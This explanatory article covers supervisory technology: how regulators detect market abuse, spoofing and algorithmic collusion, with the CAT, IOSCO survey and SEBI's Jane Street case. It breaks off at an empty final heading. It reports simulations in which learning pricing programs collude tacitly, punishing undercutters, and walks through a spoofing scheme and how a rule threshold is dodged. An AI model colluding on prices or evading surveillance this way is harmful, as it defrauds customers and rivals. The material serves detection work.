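# Supervisory technology for detecting violations by automated firms and AI agents

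## What is supervisory technology, and which automated firms does it watch?

Supervisory technology, or suptech, is technology that a public authority uses to oversee firms. For example, a securities regulator might use it to search a day's orders for signs of manipulation, and an environmental agency might use it to look for methane leaks in satellite measurements. The firms they oversee also use software to set many of their prices, place trades, pay suppliers and run plants, so a breach of the rules can now happen without any employee deciding on it. Supervisors built most of their tools for firms in which people make the decisions and software carries them out. Direct evidence on AI agents that trade or make payments on their own is recent, and much of it comes from simulations.

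The word "suptech" comes from finance, and so do its published definitions. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) defined it in *The Use of Supervisory and Regulatory Technology by Authorities and Regulated Institutions* (2020) as any financial technology that authorities use for regulation, supervision or oversight. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2019) had used a narrower definition, limited to tools that apply big data or artificial intelligence, which excludes a simple rule that flags every payment above a fixed sum. More recent usage is broad again. *The Global State of SupTech* (Amstad, 2026), a speech by the chair of the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, applies the term to any use of technology to modernise financial supervision. The broad definition is better suited to studying detection, since a simple threshold can catch a violation as well as a neural network can.

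Regtech, the counterpart to suptech, is the technology firms use for their own compliance and reporting. The same program is regtech when a bank runs it on its own traders' orders and suptech when the securities regulator runs it on the whole market. The two uses differ in how much data the program covers and who reads the results. A trader who manipulates a price through two brokers leaves each broker with only half the pattern, which may look normal on its own. Incentives also differ. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that a firm that monitors itself closely produces the evidence for its own liability, while a firm that monitors little can plead ignorance. An authority that relied only on regtech would therefore learn least about the firms with the most to hide.

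Some systems are borderline cases of supervisory technology. A 2026 report for S&P Global by Fernández, Charnay and colleagues counts as a supervisory tool a surveillance system at Deutsche Börse, an exchange operator, that links social media sentiment to trading patterns across more than 70,000 assets. It also includes a South Korean platform on which a government commission and about 130 financial institutions jointly train a model to detect phone scams. Many other suptech tools do not detect violations at all. Amstad separates tools that make old tasks faster, such as reading documents before an inspection, from tools that let supervisors see what they could not see before. Tools that search for violations mostly belong to the second group.

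### From quarterly returns to continuous data

Supervisors used to rely on occasional inspections and on returns, forms that firms filled in every quarter or year and officials read some weeks later. Some supervision still works this way. Wellington and Resch, in *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers*, describe a review of Mongolia's Financial Regulatory Commission that found many manual steps, few checks on data quality and core tasks done in Excel. The FSB attributes the move away from this model to rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which required firms to report far more, and to cheaper storage and computing, which allowed authorities to handle data on single transactions. The largest American example is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a record of orders in US stocks and options that twenty-nine exchanges and associations now govern. In November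 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to take it over and fund it with money appropriated by Congress, while firms would send in much the same data as before, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

Supervision described as "continuous" is often less than continuous. FINMA has a dashboard of the crypto-assets that Swiss institutions hold, which Amstad describes as near real-time. But the dashboard multiplies quantities that institutions report each quarter by prices that change daily. If a bank sells a token the day after it reports, the dashboard will keep counting that token until the bank's next quarterly report.

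### Four kinds of automation

An automated firm is a legal person, usually a company, that leaves a substantial part of its economic decisions or operations to software. How much this complicates a supervisor's work depends on what the software decides.

The oldest case is an algorithm that executes a strategy set by people. For example, a pension fund decides to buy half a million shares, and its broker's program splits the order into several hundred small ones spread over the day, so that the purchase does not drive up the price. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes this as automating the execution of a human decision, but not the decision itself. If the strategy is unlawful, a person chose it, and an investigator can look for the specification, the code and the emails.

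A seller can also give a program a goal, such as profit, and let it find the prices. In one common method, Q-learning, the program estimates the long-run profit from each price in each market situation. It tries different prices, updates its estimates and gradually favours the prices that have been most profitable. Aldridge recounts a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which several such programs, competing in a simulated market, settled on prices above the competitive level and kept them there by punishing any program that undercut the rest. They did this without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. An inspector who examined one of these programs would find a table of profit estimates but no instruction to collude.

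AI agents work out the steps of a task as well as the price. In Reed and colleagues' description, the user sets the goal, and the agent picks the means, calls on other software or agents for help, and acts on outside systems, for instance by starting a payment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an accounting agent that reads an invoice, checks it against the purchase order, sends it for approval and triggers the payment. An agent that buys data online may need no approval. Under x402, a payment standard that the crypto exchange Coinbase launched in 2025, the seller's server answers a request with its payment terms. The agent signs a payment in stablecoins (crypto-tokens that track a currency) and repeats the request. An intermediary checks and settles the payment before the server releases the data. The buyer needs no account with the seller,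 so a supervisor has one fewer record to examine.

The software in an automated plant controls physical equipment. At a gas compressor station, for example, a controller monitors the pipes and opens a relief valve when the pressure gets too high. The vented gas goes to a flare, which burns it. If the flare has gone out and its sensor has failed, the controller will keep sending methane into the air, as programmed, until someone visits. An inspector would have to look for the methane itself, since there is no trade or payment to examine. Reed and colleagues note that where AI runs physical processes in a regulated activity, the rules tend to require testing and certification before use. Those checks can't catch a sensor that fails years later.

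An autonomous economic agent is software that makes economic decisions, such as prices, trades or purchases, without a person approving each one. *Trading Agent Competition with Autonomous Economic Agents*, a 2021 conference paper by Minarsch, Hosseini and colleagues, was an early use of the phrase. Its programs bought and sold goods for token money on behalf of owners whose preferences they were given. The learning price-setter and the agent that buys data both fit the definition. Nannini's accounting agent fits only if the approval step is removed, and the broker's program barely fits because it decides when to buy but not whether to buy. The compressor controller doesn't fit because it makes no economic decisions, though the company that owns it may still be an automated firm.

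### Who answers to the supervisor

Supervisors license, inspect and fine firms rather than software, which holds no licence and has no money to pay a fine. Reed and colleagues show that authorities have so far held organisations responsible even when nobody there chose the outcome. When the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, it argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected the argument and held that whoever deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it. How far this principle applies when an agent's conduct was unforeseeable is a harder legal question.

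There is also no agreed definition of an "agent". Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that computer science defines agency differently from law and economics. The OECD's summary of its work, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, uses "AI agent" for a system that acts on its environment with some autonomy and "agentic AI" for several such systems working together. Osmond and Jego think this kind of distinction misplaces the risk, because a single model that can call tools in a loop already has the properties that matter. They consider an older, smaller model with permission to write to a database more of an agent than the most advanced model that only produces text.

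The EU's AI Act does not use the term "AI agent". In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) stress that legislators wrote the Act before agents were widely used, and they find it poorly suited to agents. Nannini and colleagues consider the omission deliberate, because the Act regulates AI systems by function and an agent meets every element of its definition of an AI system.

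The gap matters less for detection when a rule applies to the act itself, whatever carried it out, as with rules against dumping waste or paying a sanctioned person. Detection is harder when a rule depends on a state of mind or an agreement. Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, in order to mislead others about supply or demand, and a cartel in the classic sense requires an agreement. It is unclear where to look for intent or agreement in a learning program.

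### The steps from violation to sanction

An authority goes through six steps to penalize a violation, and some violations drop out at each one. It takes a measurement, attributes it to a firm, scores how suspicious it is, sorts the resulting alerts by urgency (triage), investigates, and imposes a sanction. The order can vary. For example, an analyst may score a methane plume before anyone knows which firm it came from.

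Measurement fails when the data do not exist, arrive late or are too coarse. A satellite that passes once a week can miss a leak that lasts an afternoon, and if the clocks of two exchanges differ by a few milliseconds, regulators may be unable to tell which of two nearly simultaneous orders came first. Attribution means tying the event to a facility, a piece of software and the legal person responsible for it. This is difficult when two compressor stations stand side by side under the same plume, or when several funds trade through one broker or one fund trades through several.

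The system scores cases either by applying a fixed rule or by anomaly detection, which compares each case with a statistical picture of normal behaviour and flags departures from it. Anomaly detection takes its standard of normal behaviour from the period when the data were collected. The FSB warned that methods built on historical data can lead to wrong inferences about the future, and that supervisors may come to watch "the risk that can be measured, rather than the risk that matters", a phrase it borrowed from Danielsson and colleagues. Anomaly detection is hard to use in a market full of new AI agents, because it would flag all of them at first and, after a year, treat their conduct as normal whether or not it was lawful.

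An alert is a case that the system flags for review, before anyone has found that a rule was broken. Triage determines which alerts officials review, and it fails when the queue is too long or a serious case is ranked too low. FINMA is developing a tool for a related task, reading documents before inspections. One model proposes anomalies, and a second, independent model checks each one against the text. Staff see only the anomalies that pass this check, and they make the decision. The tool was still a proof of concept in June 2026. The second check should reduce the number of invented anomalies, but staff would never see a real one that the second model wrongly rejected.

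Investigation turns a suspicious pattern into proof, which can take much more evidence. In Amstad's example of insider dealing, the supervisor first has to find unusual trades before a large price move. It then has to show that inside information lay behind them, for instance by tracing how the news passed from an insider to a friend and on to the trader. The second step is different with an AI agent. Reed and colleagues argue that an agent's response may be impossible to reproduce and that its stated reasons need not reflect what produced the action. The investigator then has to rely on the audit trail, the time-stamped records used to reconstruct an event, if the firm kept one.

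Even a proven case can end in a mild sanction. Reed and colleagues note that British regulators' enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm that followed official guidance need only correct its future conduct, and that regulators find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures. Other firms are insolvent or abroad by the time of the decision.

The losses compound across steps. Even if each step keeps 80% of the violations that reach it, about 26% (0.8⁶) remain after six steps.

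### Four measures of error

Any system that flags some cases and lets others pass can produce four outcomes.

| | The conduct broke a rule | The conduct was lawful |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | A: violation caught | B: false positive |
| **No alert** | C: violation missed | D: lawful case left alone |

Four ratios follow from the counts in these cells.

- Recall is the share of actual violations that the system flags, A / (A + C).
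- The false-positive rate is the share of lawful cases that it flags, B / (B + D).
- Precision is the share of alerts that concern actual violations, A / (A + B).
- The base rate is the share of all cases that are violations, (A + C) / (A + B + C + D).

The false-positive rate is the share of non-violations that a system flags, and people often confuse it with the share of alerts that are false. When violations are rare, a system with a very low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alerts.

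The ratios are hard to measure. Nobody has a list of the violations in cell C, so a supervisor can estimate recall only by planting known violations in the data, releasing gas on purpose in front of a sensor, or waiting for cases to surface by another route. Cell B is also uncertain, because when investigators drop an alert for lack of proof, the conduct may have been lawful or merely well hidden. Counting every dropped alert as a false positive makes the system look worse than it is. The results also depend on the unit counted, since a system that flags one order in a million may still flag every large trading firm over a year.

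### When detection deters

Catching violators is partly a means to an end, which is that other firms do not try. The standard condition comes from the economics of law enforcement. Let G be what a firm gains from a violation, p the chance that the violation ends in a penalty, and F the size of the penalty. The violation does not pay if

p × F > G.

If a violation gains a firm 10,000 and has a 2% chance of being detected, the penalty must exceed 10,000 / 0.02 = 500,000 to deter it. If the chance rises to 10%, a penalty above 100,000 is enough. Better detection can therefore substitute for heavier fines, and vice versa.

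The p in this formula covers all six steps, so it can be far below a system's recall. If a system flags half of all violations and one in twenty-five of those flagged leads to a fine, p is only 2%.

The condition rests on assumptions that often fail. The firm must care only about the average result, not about risk. It must also have a fair idea of p and F, because a detection system cannot deter firms that do not know about it. And it must be able to pay the fine. A company with assets of 200,000 can lose no more than that, so deterring it from a violation that gains it 10,000 takes a 5% chance of detection, however large the fine. The formula also leaves out lost customers and legal costs, which would strengthen deterrence.

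False positives weaken deterrence if they lead to penalties. If q is the chance that a firm is punished despite obeying the rules, obeying them reduces its risk of punishment only by p − q, and the condition becomes (p − q) × F > G. With p at 2% and q at 1%, the necessary penalty doubles to more than 1,000,000.

The last assumption is that whoever makes the decision responds to the threat. A pricing program that learns only from profit has not been trained on fines, so a fine will not change its prices until someone at the firm changes its objective, retrains it or switches it off. Deterrence therefore has to work through the people who choose and instruct the software, and they can respond only to risks they foresee. Reed and colleagues doubt that these people will foresee enough of the risks, because the developer who knows a model's weaknesses does not know how a bank will use it, and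 the bank does not know the weaknesses.

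## How do market regulators find abuse in orders placed by algorithms?

Market regulators collect the messages that traders send to exchanges, use them to reconstruct what the market looked like at each moment, and search for patterns that suggest manipulation. They need records of orders as well as completed trades because spoofing relies on orders that never trade. The largest recent case, India's action against Jane Street, concerns an algorithmic trading firm, not an AI agent.

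### Rebuilding the order book

An exchange keeps an order book for each share or contract, a list of the buy and sell orders that have not yet traded. An order to buy at 50.00 waits in the book until someone sells at that price or its owner cancels it. If several orders wait at the same price, the oldest trades first.

A full surveillance record contains every message that changes this list: new orders, changes to price or quantity, cancellations and trades. Each message includes a price, a quantity, a time, the trading venue (an exchange or a similar market), the broker and, ideally, the client. Some records also label the orders that an algorithm placed.

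A program rebuilds the order book by replaying the messages in sequence. A new order joins the back of the queue at its price, a cancellation removes an order, and a trade takes shares from the front. After each message, the program can calculate what every trader could see. If the record lacks the cancellation of an order for 3,000 shares, the rebuilt book will keep showing those shares after they are gone, possibly for the rest of the day.

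Message numbers show the order of events on a single exchange, but regulators depend on clocks to compare events across exchanges. Suppose a trader sells shares on one exchange and cancels its buy orders on another 50 milliseconds later. If the second exchange's clock is 100 milliseconds behind the first, the cancellation will appear to come before the sale, and the sign of manipulation will disappear. Much smaller errors can matter too. Aldridge cites a study of London Stock Exchange messages in which races between fast traders lasted only microseconds, so a clock error of one millisecond would be longer than a whole race.

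IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, surveyed 34 jurisdictions for its *Thematic Review on Technological Challenges to Effective Market Surveillance* (2025) and found that 20 legally required venues and traders to synchronise their clocks. It recommends Coordinated Universal Time as the common standard. Most of the jurisdictions without a requirement have only one venue, or one that handles nearly all trading.

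### A spoofing example

In a hypothetical example, a trader wants to sell 500 shares. The trader could sell them at once for 50.00, the highest bid, but would rather get 50.02. Other traders are already offering 600 shares at 50.02, so the trader's order has to wait behind theirs. To attract buyers, the trader then places two large buy orders slightly below 50.00, where everyone can see them but they are unlikely to trade.

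| Milliseconds | Event | Shares to buy | Shares to sell | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The account offers 500 shares at 50.02 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 200 | It bids for 3,000 shares at 49.99 and 3,000 at 49.98 | 9,000 | 3,000 | 0.50 |
| 900 | Other traders have bought all 1,100 shares offered at 50.02 | 9,000 | 1,900 | 0.65 |
| 950 | The account cancels both bids | 3,000 | 1,900 | 0.22 |

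The last column is the order imbalance, (B − S) / (B + S), where B and S are the shares waiting to buy and to sell at prices from 49.98 to 50.04. It ranges from −1, when there are only sellers, to 1, when there are only buyers. Many trading programs treat a high imbalance as a sign that the price is about to rise, so they buy. The account earns 0.02 more on each of its 500 shares, a total of 10. If it does this 300 times a day, it earns an extra 3,000 from buyers who reacted to demand that did not exist.

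Four measures would flag the account. Its own bids moved the imbalance from 0 to 0.50. It cancelled them after 750 milliseconds, a short time for such large orders. It traded on the opposite side, selling 500 shares while it displayed bids for 6,000. It also repeated the sequence 300 times. A single sequence could be a coincidence, so repetition is usually the strongest evidence.

But an honest market maker can trigger all four. A market maker posts both buy and sell orders and earns the difference between the two prices. Suppose one is low on shares, so it bids for 3,000 at 49.99 while offering 500 at 50.02. Someone buys the 500. Then the futures price drops, and the bid at 49.99 is now too high. The market maker has to cancel it within milliseconds, or a faster trader will sell to it at the old price. If it does, its record will show a large one-sided order, a quick cancellation and a sale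 on the other side. This may happen hundreds of times a day.

A better test is to check what triggered the cancellations. A market maker that has just sold 500 shares usually has a reason to buy them back, so if it withdraws its bids right after a sale, there should be another explanation, such as the fall in futures. If the account's bids vanish after its own sales even when no other price has moved, and stay in place when it has sold nothing, the innocent explanation is hard to defend. The investigator also checks whether the large bids ever trade, and whether the account replaces them at a new price, as a market maker normally would. These checks do not settle the question of intent.

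### Fixed rules, trained models and anomaly detection

A fixed rule turns the pattern into thresholds. It might raise an alert when, at least 20 times in a day, an account orders more than 5,000 shares, trades on the other side, and cancels the order within one second of placing it. The regulator needs someone who already knows the pattern to choose sensible limits, but staff can explain every alert in court. The rule misses a spoofer who waits 1.1 seconds before cancelling, and any scheme that nobody has described.

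Supervised models learn from past cases labelled abusive or lawful, and estimate how closely a new case resembles the abusive ones. Such a model can catch a spoofer who cancels orders after 1.1 seconds to evade a one-second rule, because it also weighs other signs of spoofing. But the labels can be wrong, since regulators prove few spoofing cases and trading they never investigated tends to be labelled lawful. A model trained on undetected spoofing with that label learns to classify similar trading as lawful.

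Anomaly detection requires a long record of trading but no labels. France's market regulator, the AMF, told IOSCO that its surveillance team uses clustering, which sorts traders or trades into groups with similar features. An account that fits no group, or suddenly moves from one group to another, is worth investigating. Like other forms of anomaly detection, clustering can miss abuse that is common enough to look normal and flag a lawful strategy because it is new.

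Because these methods have different weaknesses, a regulator gains from using them together. For instance, a rule can catch the known pattern while clustering finds accounts for an analyst to examine. The cases the analyst confirms then become labels for a supervised model. At the end of 2023, 29% of the jurisdictions in IOSCO's review used machine learning to analyse trades and orders. Most surveillance systems had no alerts specific to high-frequency trading, in which programs send orders within fractions of a second. Regulators generally designed their alerts to respond to conduct, whether by a person or a program. The AMF and FINRA, which oversees American brokers, were among the few with alerts for conduct that only fast programs can carry out.

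The chief executive of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026) that the FCA was exploring agentic AI as a "first responder" to speed up its monitoring of wholesale markets. The FCA has a billion rows of data a day to work with. A person reading one row per second would need about 32 years to read them all, so software has to make the first selection with or without an agent. An agent could add the next step, such as collecting an account's other trades and checking for news before an analyst opens the file.

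The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) was in the final stages of testing an AI tool for detecting market abuse with national authorities, according to *The Rise of AI-Enabled SupTech* (Finberg, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells reporting services to firms. Finberg adds that several national authorities have announced AI tools, some already in use. Neither Rathi nor Finberg gives a recall or precision figure for any of these tools, so it is too early to say whether they beat a well-tuned set of rules.

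The FCA still relies heavily on firms to find abuse themselves. In an earlier speech, *Renaissance at market speed*, Rathi (2026) called market participants the first line of defence and asked them for surveillance that keeps up with the market. Rathi also accepted that people cannot approve every trading decision and sometimes cannot understand why a program made one. These limits weaken that defence, because a compliance officer who cannot explain a trade will struggle to judge whether to report it.

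### What American and European regulators collect

A regulator can apply these methods only to data it has. If the account in the spoofing example sold on one American exchange and placed its false bids on another, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would show both the sales and the bids. According to the legal website Securities Lawyer 101, the system originated in Rule 613, which the SEC adopted after the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes.

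The CAT has been expensive, and the industry has fought over who pays. Its initial 2025 budget was more than $248 million. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding plan as arbitrary but left the system in place, according to the law firm Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The SEC then loosened some requirements to cut costs. CAT LLC, the company that runs the system, planned to spend $156.4 million in 2026, according to its *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025). Because there was no approved funding model, the company budgeted for no income and projected that its $119.1 million reserve would run out in the third quarter.

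The SEC has since approved a temporary funding model, which splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker (*SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*). A brokers' association and the trading firm Citadel Securities went back to the same court and asked it to suspend the SEC's order. In May 2026 the industry group SIFMA asked to support their case and that request in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026).

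The SEC's November 2026 proposal to take over the CAT would end this dispute, but Congress would then decide each year how much surveillance to fund. Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that the proposal would also abolish Rule 613. SIFMA (2026) supports the plan. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1, so for now the exchanges and associations remain in charge of the CAT.

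Cutting costs can also leave gaps in the data. Sidley notes that exchanges have proposed leaving out options market makers' quotes. This would save storage, but anyone rebuilding an option's order book would lack many of the orders that traders saw at the time.

The EU system starts with trades, which investment firms report in a standard format. National authorities exchange these reports through a shared system called TREM. Trading venues keep records of orders, also in a standard format. In the spoofing example, the transaction reports would show a sale of 500 shares but not the bids for 6,000, so the authority would need the venue's order records to see them. IOSCO found that the authorities in the Netherlands and Liechtenstein lacked some relevant data, notably on orders and cancellations.

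The transaction reports also contain errors. According to Finberg, ESMA found that the two sides of a trade sometimes report different prices, quantities or times. An investigator can often reconcile two prices by hand, but a wrong time is more harmful when the case depends on whether a cancellation came before or after a sale.

### Gaps in surveillance worldwide

IOSCO received 35 responses from regulators in 34 jurisdictions, covering their position as of December 2023. The regulators assessed themselves, and the reviewers did not verify every answer. Twenty-four jurisdictions reported that they could monitor trading in real time or close to it, and only four reported having no automated surveillance.

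Thirteen jurisdictions had no automated surveillance of products traded on several venues. This count somewhat overstates the gap, because IOSCO's own statistics list only one trading venue each for the Bahamas, Israel and Liechtenstein, which are among the thirteen, and in Italy one venue dominates. Where trading is spread across venues, a regulator needs this surveillance to catch a trader who places false orders on one exchange and sells on another. Six jurisdictions with several venues could not analyse orders and trades together across those venues, even by hand.

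Ten authorities could store or analyse only a limited amount of high-frequency data. Seven of them oversee simpler markets, some of which may have no high-frequency trading. The other three were the authorities of Argentina, Bulgaria and Mexico.

Argentina, the Bahamas, Chile, Croatia, Ecuador and Jordan did not regularly test or recalibrate their systems. Fixing this is inexpensive, but ignoring it can cause serious problems. Suppose a regulator flags orders left open for less than one second at a time when traders typically leave them open for ten. If faster programs bring the typical time down to half a second, the rule will constantly flag ordinary trading, and staff will learn to ignore it.

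The weakest results concerned trading across borders. Eighteen jurisdictions had never mapped how much foreign trading in related products they could see. About 70% of jurisdictions reported no gaps in their cross-border surveillance, but many of those had not checked. Of the jurisdictions that had done the mapping, 55% found gaps.

### India's case against Jane Street

Jane Street is an American firm that trades with its own money, largely through algorithms. On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused it of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank stocks, to profit from options on the index. An index option pays out according to the level of the index on a set day, the expiry day.

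The alleged scheme depends on the options market being much larger than the market for the underlying stocks. *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), which the National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) sent to its members, gives figures for 17 January 2024, an expiry day. Turnover in Bank Nifty options, converted into the equivalent amount of stock, was 353 times the turnover in the index's 12 stocks. About 1.6 million traders bought or sold the options, while only 4,675 traded all three of the largest stocks in the index. A firm with enough money could therefore move the index by trading the stocks and profit from its options.

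SEBI alleges that Jane Street did so in two phases. In the first, that morning, the firm bought stocks and futures in the index worth more than 4,370 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), according to Punjab Kesari's *Jane Street Group penalised of over Rs 4000 crore by SEBI*. The purchases supposedly pushed the index up. Meanwhile, the firm built an options position that would gain if the index fell. The legal directory Legal 500 says that position was equivalent to 39,426 crore rupees of stock. In the second phase, the firm sold 5,372 crore rupees of stocks and futures, which pushed the index back down. It made 735 crore rupees in profit that day.

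The firm could afford to lose money on the stocks. For each 1% the index fell, the options would gain roughly 394 crore rupees, while the morning's purchases would lose about 44 crore.

SEBI described a second pattern, "extended marking the close", in which the firm sold heavily in the last hour of trading to lower the level at which the options paid out. According to *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (Kansal, 2025), SEBI identified 18 suspect expiry days in total between January 2023 and March 2025.

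None of the four spoofing measures is designed to catch this kind of scheme, because the scheme relies on real purchases and sales. To find it, a regulator has to look at stocks, futures and options together, across all of a firm's companies. SEBI alleges that Jane Street used an Indian subsidiary because the rules bar foreign investors from buying and selling the same shares within a day, according to National Herald's *Jane Street manipulated markets through complex trades on expiry days*. SEBI first linked the group's companies through the internet domain they had given when opening their trading accounts, but a firm that wanted to hide the link could have used different domains.

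SEBI's first lead came from newspaper reports, not an automated alert. In April 2024 newspapers covered an American lawsuit in which Jane Street accused a rival of using its secret strategy for Indian options. SEBI then began to examine Jane Street's trading, and in July it asked the National Stock Exchange to do the same. In December SEBI noticed unusual volatility on expiry days and a few traders with exceptionally large positions, and it set up a special team. The exchange sent Jane Street a warning letter in February 2025. SEBI says the firm was still taking very large positions in May.

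The team used the firm's profits to choose which days to study closely. Over 27 months, Jane Street had made about 43,289 crore rupees on index options and lost about 7,687 crore on futures and stocks. Bank Nifty options accounted for 40% of the options profit, so the team calculated the firm's daily profits in them and then examined the trading behind those profits. According to the order, profit is not evidence of wrongdoing, and only the trading patterns count. But choosing days by profit means that the sample would be less likely to include days on which the firm tried to move the index and failed, and those days would help show how much influence its trades had.

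SEBI barred Jane Street from the market and ordered it to hand over 4,843 crore rupees of alleged unlawful gains, or about $570 million according to Fortune (2025). The firm deposited the money in escrow. SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025) confirmed that the trading ban would lapse after the deposit, but that the firm must still refrain from the alleged conduct.

Jane Street denies manipulation. Its lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that the bank stocks moved regardless of its trading and had risen when it sold, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). This argument is weaker than it sounds, since a price can rise despite a large sale and would have risen further without it. Regulators can test the argument by rebuilding the order book and comparing prices just before and after each of the firm's trades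 with prices around similar trades by others.

The firm's other argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that the exchange's report of November 2024 and a report by SEBI's own surveillance department a month later found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). Both reports covered January 2023 to April 2024, which includes 17 January 2024, SEBI's main example. If the firm describes the reports correctly, either two surveillance teams missed a manipulation worth hundreds of crores in a single day, or experts disagree about whether the same trades were manipulation. Jane Street also wants to see the complaint that it says led SEBI to set up its special team.

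Jane Street's current appeal seeks access to documents and does not challenge SEBI's order itself. The firm wants full order logs, with times, prices, quantities and the other party to each trade. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that SEBI said it had already supplied the material it relied on, and that the other parties were irrelevant because it had not accused anyone of colluding with the firm. VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026) reports that SEBI's lawyer called the requests "absurd" and said the firm had received 10 gigabytes of data but had never answered the order.

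SEBI used the same approach in another case in September 2026, when it acted against two related firms that it accused of distorting futures prices to profit from options on smaller, less liquid stocks, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

On 21 October 2026, the tribunal reserved its decision on Jane Street's document requests. SEBI was still investigating then, more than 15 months after the order, and had not issued a show-cause notice, with which a regulator formally asks a firm to answer charges. Jane Street will get its money back if the investigation clears it. As of early October, the firm had not resumed trading in India.

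## Can tests reveal collusion between pricing or trading algorithms?

Spoofing leaves a pattern in one account's orders, but collusion involves several firms, and each firm's own prices may look ordinary. With good data on costs and demand, an authority can often tell that prices are above the competitive level. It is much harder to show that the firms' programs keep prices high through the threat of retaliation. The clearest demonstrations come from simulations, where researchers can rerun the market.

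In a conventional cartel, managers agree on a price, watch for members who undercut it, and punish those who do. They leave emails and witnesses, and competition authorities offer immunity to the first firm that confesses. The truck maker MAN, for example, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*). When pricing programs collude tacitly, there may be no message or agreement to find, and nobody at either firm who intended the collusion or could confess to it.

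### The profit-gain index

Most experiments measure collusion with the profit-gain index:

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

Here π is the sellers' average profit. πN is their average profit under competition, when no seller could earn more by changing only its own price (a Nash equilibrium). πM is what each would earn if a monopolist set all the prices. The index is 0 under competition, 1 under perfect collusion, and negative when sellers undercut each other to below the competitive price.

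*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) applies the index to a simulated market used in many of these experiments. In the version with two sellers, each unit costs 1 to supply, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The table applies the market's demand formula to 1,000 potential customers, some of whom buy nothing.

| Price both sellers charge | Customers per seller | Profit per seller | Index |
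|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 490 | 98 | −1.07 |
| 1.47 (competitive) | 472 | 222 | 0 |
| 1.62 | 451 | 280 | 0.50 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 367 | 338 | 1 |

At a price of 1.62, the index is (280 − 222) / (338 − 222) = 58 / 116 = 0.50. Some researchers use prices instead of profits in the same formula, which gives only 0.33 here because the first increases above the competitive price raise profit the most. So scores from different papers are not always comparable.

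Calculating the index requires knowing the sellers' costs. If each unit really cost 1.16, 1.62 would be the competitive price and the index would be 0. In a simulation the researcher sets the cost, but an authority has to estimate it, often from figures the firms supply.

A high index also doesn't show why prices are high. When both sellers charge 1.92, either one could cheat by cutting its price to 1.66. If its rival stayed at 1.92, the cheater would earn 410 instead of 338, a gain of 72. But if the rival responded with the competitive price and both earned 222 in the next period, the cheater would lose 116 compared with cooperating. The threat of one such period is therefore enough to make cheating unprofitable. Without that threat, the high price lasts only until one of the programs learns that undercutting is profitable.

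### Price screens

A price screen is a statistical search for patterns that cartels tend to produce. One pattern is low price variance, since cartel members often hold prices steady when costs change. Another is a structural break, a sudden, lasting change in the level or behaviour of prices that might mark the start of a cartel. A third is matched moves, in which rivals change their prices together.

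A basic screen needs only each seller's prices over time, so it is the easiest test to run across a whole market. Idowu and colleagues report that regulators of wholesale electricity markets routinely screen bids for compressed prices, structural breaks and signs that generators are jointly withholding capacity. Researchers have also trained models on proven bid-rigging cases in public procurement, and some worked well in countries other than the one the training data came from. Idowu and colleagues' summary gives no recall or precision for any of these screens. There is also no comparable set of proven cases of tacit collusion between algorithms to train a model on.

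Ordinary events can trigger all of these screens. Two petrol stations may raise their prices by three cents on the same day because the wholesale price rose by three cents the day before. A tax change can cause a structural break. An authority can remove some of these false positives by adding cost data, but matching price changes remain ambiguous even when costs are constant. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) calculated that a seller in the simulated market that cares only about its current profit would match 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut, because it would otherwise lose too many customers.

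Tran and Yu showed that matched price moves can mislead researchers. An earlier study found that the prices of language-model agents followed their rivals' previous prices, and treated this as evidence of punishment. Tran and Yu found the same correlation in an agent whose goal covered only the current period, so it had no reason to punish rivals. Screens for matched moves can also miss real cartels, because two sellers that charge the same high price in every period make no moves to match.

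The best-known field evidence on pricing algorithms comes from German petrol stations. A 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, cited by Lee and Park, found that margins increased after stations adopted algorithmic pricing. This evidence comes from real customers rather than a simulation, but higher margins could mean that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, that they had learned similar habits, or that they were better than the previous managers at estimating what drivers would pay. Stations with no competitor nearby are a useful comparison because they have nobody to collude with. If their margins rose just as much, collusion would be a poor explanation.

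### Forcing a price cut

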